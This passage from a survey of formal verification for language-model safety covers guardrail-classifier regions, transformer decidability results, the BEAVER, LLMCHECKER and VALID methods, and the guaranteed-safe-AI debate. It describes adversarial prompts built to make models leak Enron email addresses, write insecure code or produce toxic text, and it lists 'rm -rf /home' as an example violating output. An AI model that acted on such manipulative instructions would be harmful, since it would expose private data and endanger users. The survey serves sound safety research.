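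Kezins and colleagues attribute the 23 per cent to the way the larger model spreads its representations of harm over a wide area, but much of it follows from the number of entries in each prompt's representation. A new value has a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of 9,900 earlier values from the same source, and a prompt is inside the box only if every entry is within range. If the entries were independent, a box with 768 of them, as in the smallest GPT-2, would contain 86 per cent of new prompts, and one with 4,096, as in Llama-3.1-8B, would contain 44 per cent. Fitting the rotation to the same 9,900 prompts lowers the figure further, because it makes the box tighter for those prompts than for new ones. More prompts would widen the box, so the result may reflect the size of the sample more than how Llama represents harm.

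### Replacing the box with a distribution

The second kind of region in the study has no sharp edge. Kezins and colleagues fit a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions, to the harmful vectors. A linear function of a Gaussian vector is itself Gaussian, so if component c has weight π_c and its values of w'x + b have mean m_c and standard deviation s_c, the probability that a vector from the mixture gets flagged is

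the sum over c of π_c × [1 − Φ((ln(τ/(1 − τ)) − m_c)/s_c)],

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The results are 90 per cent for GPT-2, 80 for Llama and 55 for BERT. With the threshold lowered to the score of the lowest-scoring harmful test prompt, BERT rises to 100 per cent and GPT-2 to 98. Llama's threshold was already at that level.

These percentages estimate how often a classifier flags harmful text, much like the violation probability of a policy, and they are accurate only if the mixture describes such text well. The table gives reason to doubt this, since Llama's classifier flagged all 100 harmful test prompts but has an estimated coverage of 80 per cent, and BERT's flagged 86 but has an estimated coverage of 55 per cent. For Llama, 10,000 prompts are too few to estimate all the correlations between the vector's entries, so the mixture treats the entries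 as uncorrelated within each component. This can distort the spread of the scores. Counting how many of the 10,000 prompts score above τ would give the share directly, without assuming a distribution.

### Between text and vector

All of these checks cover only the last linear step, not the many layers that turn a text into a vector. As with the image concepts taken from CLIP, a counterexample may therefore be a vector that no input produces, and a harmful input may fall outside the region. Attackers will look for such inputs by trying wording that the model represents as harmless. Counterexamples are also hard to use because, as Kezins and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can turn the vector back into a prompt, so a developer cannot confirm the fault or add the prompt to the training data.

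A region in representation space also depends on the model it constrains. Further training changes the layers before the last step and moves the vectors they produce, so a box or polytope drawn for the old version may enclose the vectors of different inputs in the new one. The written rule still applies after further training, and developers can use its labelled examples to redraw the region.

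## What can be proved about a language model's compliance?

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of length ten. A proof that a language model obeys a rule on prompts of this length has to cover all of them, although nobody could run the model on more than a tiny fraction.

Suppose a verifier can only send prompts to the model and read the answers, and it has tried every prompt in the region except one without finding a violation. It still has to try the last prompt, because a model that breaks the rule only there could have given the same answers to all the others. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that, in the worst case, a sound verifier of this kind needs a number of queries proportional to the size of the region. At a billion prompts per second, a region of 10⁴⁷ prompts would take about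 3 × 10³⁰ years to check.

This limit applies only to verifiers that can do no more than run the model and observe its outputs. The verifiers for robots and aircraft avoid it by using the network's weights, because one calculation on the weights can cover infinitely many inputs. Most language models are transformers, however, and using a transformer's weights helps less than one might hope.

### When the verifier can read the weights

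*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether a given transformer accepts any input. If accepting an input means breaking the rule on it, the question is whether a counterexample to compliance exists. The paper proves that no algorithm can answer this question for every transformer of the kind that theorists usually study. The question is decidable for transformers that use fixed-width arithmetic, as real computers do. But in some settings it is still NEXPTIME-hard, which means that even checking a proposed solution can take exponential time.

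Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, analyse a simplified transformer in which each position in the text copies information from exactly one other position. They prove that the same question is EXPSPACE-complete for these transformers, which places it among the hardest problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. Deciding whether two such transformers accept the same inputs is equally hard. A developer who verifies a model and then fine-tunes it therefore has no generally efficient way to check that it still behaves the same way.

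The proof uses a small transformer that checks a very long calculation. The input text records a counter row by row, with a binary label on every cell. At each cell, attention finds the most recent earlier cell with the same label, and the transformer checks that the counter changed correctly between the two. In this way, a transformer whose size grows only polynomially with n can reject every text except the complete record of a counter with 2ⁿ digits. The shortest text it accepts has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols, which is more than 10³⁰⁸ for n = 10.

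Nobody will ever type a prompt of that length, and real models accept a limited number of tokens. Under such a limit, any violating prompt is short enough to write down and confirm by running the model once, at least if the rule concerns the next token. This puts the search in NP, as with ReLU networks. The theorem is therefore less discouraging in practice than it sounds, although being in NP doesn't guarantee a fast method. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't encode such large counters and may be easier to verify. They judge that verification has made substantial practical progress on feed-forward networks but that transformers remain largely out of reach.

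### Structured prompts and weighted automata

Agarwal and colleagues propose restricting the region to a structured set of prompts. For example, a template might allow one of 100 greetings, then one of 1,000 requests, then "please" any number of times. The template allows infinitely many prompts, but a finite automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows labeled with tokens, describes the set completely.

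They also want to replace the transformer with a weighted automaton, in which every arrow carries a number. The automaton's value for a text is the product of the numbers along a path that spells the text, added up over all such paths. In matrix form,

f(w₁w₂…wₙ) = ν'M(w₁)M(w₂)…M(wₙ)τ,

with one matrix M for each token, a starting vector ν and a final vector τ. Combining this automaton with the one for the template gives a third, which represents the model's outputs on exactly the prompts in the set.

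The conversion starts from the observation that attention computes a weighted average, which a program can update one token at a time. Suppose the first token has weight 1 and value 2, and the second has weight 3 and value 6. The program stores a total weight of 1 and an average of 2, then updates them to 4 and

2 × ¼ + 6 × ¾ = 5.

The published construction mistakenly divides this result by the total weight a second time, which can be fixed by leaving out that division. A more serious limitation is that the program needs the prompt's last token before it starts, because the weights depend on it. With one layer, the program could keep a separate average for every possible last token. The paper covers only this case, and the workaround fails in deeper transformers, where the weights depend on the whole prompt.

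The automaton then comes from a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text, a column for every possible ending, and the model's output on the joined text in each cell. If the table has rank r, an automaton with r states can reproduce it. But with 50,000 tokens, and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens each, the table has about 6 × 10¹⁸ cells. Filling it means running the model on every text of up to four tokens, which is the exhaustive search the automaton was supposed to avoid. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the computation grows exponentially with length, and they have not yet tried the method on a real transformer.

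Even if an automaton matched the model exactly, some rules would remain impossible to check. Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that no algorithm can decide, for every weighted automaton, whether any text gives it a value above a given threshold. The paper's second contribution is a more modest statistical test of whether a model's outputs follow nearly the same distribution as a known automaton's. The number of samples this test needs also grows exponentially with length.

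### All the answers to one prompt

A language model usually chooses its tokens at random, so a single prompt has a vast number of possible responses. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025; described here from a version revised in 2026) bounds the probability that the model's response to a given prompt obeys a rule. The rule can be any deterministic program that labels a finished response as compliant or violating, such as a search for forbidden strings or a toxicity classifier.

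BEAVER stores the possible responses as a tree. The root is the empty response, every branch adds a token, and the probability of reaching a node is the product of the token probabilities along the way. The program repeats two steps:

1. Pick the unresolved node with the highest probability.
2. If it is a finished response, apply the rule. If it is unfinished, run the model once to get the probabilities of all the next tokens, and add these as new unresolved nodes.

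Suppose that BEAVER has so far confirmed that responses with a total probability of 0.70 comply with the rule and that responses with a total probability of 0.20 violate it, leaving 0.10 in unresolved nodes of the tree. The model's probability of complying is then between 0.70, if everything unresolved violates the rule, and 0.80, if everything unresolved complies. Bounds calculated this way are valid whenever the program stops. A developer who requires at least 0.9 already knows that the prompt fails, but one who requires 0.75 has to let the program continue.

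In the paper's example, a user asks for a command to list all files in a directory, and the rule forbids any response containing "rm", "chmod" or "/etc/passwd". The table shows each finished response that BEAVER classifies.

| Response | Probability | Verdict | Runs of the model so far | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ls -la | 0.30 | Compliant | 3 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| ls | 0.18 | Compliant | 3 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
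| echo ~ | 0.10 | Compliant | 7 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| rm -rf /home | 0.09 | Violating | 8 | 0.58 | 0.91 |

BEAVER then stops, because every unresolved node has a probability below the chosen tolerance of 0.08. If the requirement is 0.9, the prompt is still undecided. But any response that begins with "rm" or "chmod" breaks the rule, whatever follows. If BEAVER checks unfinished responses too, it can discard both branches immediately, which lowers the upper bound to 0.83 and avoids three runs of the model.

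Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no search order reaches a given tolerance with fewer runs than BEAVER's. A longer response can never be more probable than its beginning, so a node above the tolerance can be found only by expanding all the nodes before it, which are also above the tolerance. BEAVER expands exactly the nodes above the tolerance. The theorem does not cover finding violations. In the tests, a search rule that favoured branches near known violations certified one or two more prompts as failing in each setting, but needed 1.3 to 1.7 times as many runs.

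A real vocabulary would make the tree enormous, so BEAVER keeps at most the 500 most likely tokens at each node and 10,000 unresolved nodes in total. It counts everything it drops as possibly compliant, which keeps both bounds valid.

### What BEAVER found

The experiments tested five openly available models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on three tasks with 300 prompts each. Every prompt combined a request with instructions designed to make the model misbehave.

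- Privacy: the response must not contain any of 3,294 email addresses from the archive of the bankrupt company Enron.
- Code: the response must not match a list of insecure programming patterns.
- Toxicity: a classifier must not give the response, or any beginning of it, a toxicity score of 0.5 or more.

Responses could have up to 16 tokens in the privacy task and 32 in the other two. The paper calls a prompt "risky" if the model's probability of violating the rule is more than 10 per cent, and "safe" otherwise. The table shows how many prompts BEAVER proved risky, proved safe or left undecided.

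| Model | Privacy | Code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

No model was best at everything. Qwen3-4B had by far the fewest risky prompts for toxicity but about as many as Gemma for code. Nearly half of the verdicts for code were undecided. When Wadhwa and colleagues cut the tolerance for Qwen3-4B from 0.01 to 0.0001, the number of undecided code prompts fell from 176 to 99, but the average number of runs per prompt rose from about 220 to 6,100.

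On toxicity, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling-based verifier did, but on code it proved only 1.2 times as many. On privacy, the two reached almost the same verdicts, though sampling needed 13 times as many runs.

The figure of 7.6 is less informative about ordinary testing than it seems, because the sampling verifier also had to give certain bounds. That verifier counts only the exact probabilities of the different responses it has drawn, so 20 toxic responses with a probability of one in a million each would account for only 0.002 per cent of the total. A statistician would conclude from the same 20 responses that toxic output is common. Even five toxic responses out of 20 would establish a rate above 10 per cent with about 96 per cent confidence. Drawing 20 responses of at most 32 tokens takes at most 640 runs of the model. BEAVER used 511 on average for Llama,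 whose responses to these prompts were toxic at least 76 per cent of the time on average. For prompts like these, BEAVER's advantage over ordinary testing is that its verdict can't be wrong by chance.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, also search the tree of responses, but they use the model's internal activations to find the branches most likely to be harmful. Their method proves a lower bound on the probability of harm, so it can show that a prompt is risky but not that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues tested their own implementation of it on 50 prompts per task, with the same budget as BEAVER. On the toxicity task with Gemma, it proved 20 prompts risky and BEAVER proved 47. That comparison used a threshold of 10 per cent, whereas Nazeri and colleagues focus on extremely rare harms. For these, a search that targets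 harmful branches should have more of an advantage over one that starts with the most likely responses.

### From one prompt to many

Each of BEAVER's proofs covers a single prompt. Adding one word to the prompt produces a new tree, so the old proof no longer applies. In the terms used for robots, the region is a single point, although the proof covers nearly everything the policy might do there.

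Wadhwa and colleagues return to statistics to draw conclusions about many prompts. For privacy, they combined each of 50 requests with 200 sets of manipulative instructions, making 10,000 prompts, and drew 300 at random. BEAVER proved 145 risky for Gemma, the lowest number for any of the models. They calculate, with 95 per cent confidence, that at least 42 per cent of the 10,000 prompts are risky. In the introduction, they claim the 42 per cent for all the tasks, but their results support it only for privacy. The lowest figures are 27 per cent for code and 14 per cent for toxicity.

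The confidence level applies to each model separately. Taken together, the paper's 99 per cent intervals give at least 95 per cent confidence that the share of risky privacy prompts is 40 per cent or more for each of the five models.

The result applies to prompts that researchers wrote to provoke violations, and ordinary users may never send similar ones. Each privacy prompt listed five people's names and email addresses, all at the same provider or company, before asking for a sixth person's address. A model can sometimes guess the address from this pattern, and a correct guess breaks the rule just as a memorised address does.

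The proofs also assume that the model draws each token with its original probability. If Qwen3-4B is instead set to always choose the most likely token, the number of risky toxicity prompts falls from 52 to 31. If a model is available only through an interface that hides these probabilities, its developer can run BEAVER on it but outsiders can't.

Response length is the hardest limit to overcome. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a particular 32-token response has a probability of 3.4 per cent, well above the tolerance. A particular 500-token response has a probability of about 10⁻²³, so BEAVER would have to resolve an enormous number of responses before the bounds moved. BEAVER counts a response as finished when it cuts it off after 32 tokens, but useful instructions for making a weapon would take hundreds.

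Models that reason before they answer make this worse, because the reasoning alone can run to thousands of tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore sampled the reasoning and applied BEAVER only to the answer that followed. For the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B, they looked at 164 cases in which the code drafted during the reasoning passed the security check. BEAVER proved the final answer risky in 80 of them. In the cases they inspected, the draft had passed only because it stopped before the dangerous line, so checking the reasoning alone would have missed the fault.

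### Model checking of outputs

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) builds a similar tree but uses it to answer different questions. Its tool, LLMCHECKER, turns the tree into a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. It then passes the chain to a model checker, a program that computes the probability that a statement about how the chain changes over time is true. The statement can cover the whole text, such as "the readability score stays above a given level at every step".

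At each node, the tool keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities reach a combined threshold α, with a maximum of k tokens. All other tokens lead to a single end state. For the opening "The player won because", with α = 0.8, k = 15 and five new tokens, Mistral-7B's chain had about 255,000 states and took over 13 hours to build and check. In this chain, the probability that the text came to lean towards male terms was 3.65 per cent, and towards female terms 0.3 per cent.

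The end state makes these numbers hard to interpret. If the tool keeps 80 per cent of the probability at each of five steps, it keeps only 33 per cent overall. The true probability of male terms could therefore be anywhere from 3.65 to about 71 per cent. For the same reason, a result of zero proves only that the most likely continuations are free of the problem. BEAVER also drops unlikely tokens but adds their probability to the upper bound, so its user can see how much is unknown. LLMCHECKER could report the probability of reaching the end state, which would turn its results into proper bounds.

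The method is better suited to finding bad text, because the branches it omits can only add to the probability. For the opening words of *Lolita*, Gemma-7B had a probability of at least 33 per cent of coming close to the original text within five tokens, compared with 6 per cent for Gemma-2B.

### A bound for every prompt

In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) obtain a proof that holds for every prompt, including attacks not yet invented, by changing the system instead of analysing the model as it is. They aim to keep a chatbot on its subject, so that a medical assistant can't be talked into giving advice on tax fraud.

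The method, VALID, adds a small "guide" model G, trained from scratch only on text about the permitted subject. The main model L receives the prompt x and proposes a response y of N tokens. The system accepts the response if

L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y),

where k sets how strict the test is. Otherwise it asks for another proposal, and after T failures it declines to answer.

The proof is short. On any one attempt, the system can return y only if y passes the test, and then the probability that L proposed it was at most 2^(kN) × G(y). With T attempts, the probability of returning y is therefore at most

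T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

The prompt doesn't appear in this bound because the guide never sees the prompt. However an attacker words the request, G(y) stays the same.

Suppose k = 5, T = 1 and the response has 20 tokens. If the guide gives each token of an off-topic response a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, the bound is 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻²⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. If it gives each token of a medical answer a probability of 2⁻⁴, the bound is 2²⁰. This is more than 1, so it doesn't restrict the medical answer, which is the desired result.

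Emde and colleagues tried this with Llama-3-8B as the main model and a guide with 184 million parameters trained on medical questions and answers. Without the test, the main model scored 73.4 per cent on a medical benchmark. When k was strict enough to keep the probability of each off-topic response in their test set below 10⁻⁵, the score fell to 66.7 per cent because the system also rejected some correct answers. With a limit of 10⁻¹⁰, the score fell to 47.7 per cent.

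Each bound applies to one exact response, but there are many ways to explain tax fraud. For a service that handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one off-topic response a year, Emde and colleagues recommend a bound of about 10⁻⁹. The service handles about 315 million requests a year, so this bound is enough for any single forbidden response. But if there are 1,000 forbidden responses, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹, the service could produce about 300 of them a year. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the bounds for all forbidden responses is intractable, so they use the largest bound among a finite list of examples instead.

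A response can stay on topic and still be unsafe, as when a medical chatbot gives the wrong dose of a drug. If the guide accepts "Once a year" as an answer about tax returns, it will also accept those words as an answer to "How often should I shower?" A small guide often can't distinguish a correct statement from its opposite, so Emde and colleagues doubt that the method can align a model with what people want.

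The methods cover different parts of the problem:

| Method | Prompts covered | Responses covered | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wadhwa and colleagues (BEAVER) | One | All, up to a short maximum length | Lower and upper bounds on compliance |
| Nazeri and colleagues | One | Those the search finds | A lower bound on harm |
| Gross and colleagues (LLMCHECKER) | One | The likeliest, for 2 to 10 tokens | Probabilities within the part of the tree it keeps |
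| Emde and colleagues (VALID) | All | One exact response at a time | An upper bound on that response |

Proving that a language model follows a safety rule would usually require a bound on the total probability of all violating responses, for every prompt in a large region. None of these methods provides one. The box check for guardrail classifiers does cover a region, but only in the classifier's last step.

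### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proving claims about the consequences of an AI system's outputs. The framework has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the outputs affect the system's surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which has to prove that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who both co-wrote the 2024 paper, had described provably safe systems as "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

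One way to apply the framework is to check every output before anyone acts on it. Suppose a language model proposes speeds for a robot that is one metre from a wall and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. The world model is the braking formula, under which a robot at speed v needs v²/2 metres to stop. The specification is that the robot never hits the wall. The verifier accepts any speed up to 1.4 metres per second, since the robot can stop before the wall. This check covers all 10⁴⁷ prompts because it depends only on the proposed speed.

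Critics reply that nobody has an adequate world model or specification for the dangers people worry about most. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs deal with symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a verifier would need accurate data about the world's initial state. The proof about the robot no longer holds if the "wall" is a person who steps forward.

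Dalrymple and colleagues had already pointed out that a world model needn't be complete. It needs only as much detail as the specification and the setting require. An engineer can also make the model deliberately loose, so that it allows for everything that might plausibly happen. Suppose it lets the person walk towards the robot at up to 2 metres per second. The robot can no longer guarantee that they never touch, so the specification has to change too, perhaps to "the robot must have stopped before any contact". While the robot brakes for v seconds, the person covers 2v metres, so the condition becomes

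v²/2 + 2v ≤ 1,

which allows speeds up to 0.45 metres per second. If the person might run at 10 metres per second, the limit drops to 0.1. The proof survives a poorly known world, but the robot pays for it in speed.

The strength of this reply depends on whether any useful output can still pass verification once the world model allows for enough possibilities to be trusted. For a warehouse robot, some probably can. For a chatbot, the world model would have to predict what readers do with an answer. If it allows for a reader who might misuse any fact about chemistry, the verifier has to reject help with chemistry homework as well as weapon recipes.

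Specifications for text raise a similar difficulty. Wadhwa and colleagues accept that harmfulness has no complete formal definition, and that no algorithm can decide in general whether code is secure. They argue that benchmarks and human testers rely on the same imperfect checks, so a proof is at least no worse than the alternatives. That is a fair answer to someone who trusts benchmarks, but it doesn't address Dickson's objection that people may mistake a guarantee about an imperfect description for a guarantee about the world.

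Two studies, each sharing an author with the proposal, give some idea of the progress up to 2026. The image-based braking study, co-written by Clark Barrett, has all three parts but covers only a simple simulated car. Dalrymple's work with Soletskyi on training with global bounds reached 40 inputs.

Alessandro Abate, who also co-wrote the proposal, is a co-author of the paper by Nazeri and colleagues that gives lower bounds on harmful output from language models. Yoshua Bengio, another of the proposal's authors, has called for upper bounds on harmful behaviour, and Emde and colleagues present their certificates as a step towards that goal. Both methods evaluate the text itself, and neither models what happens after somebody reads it.
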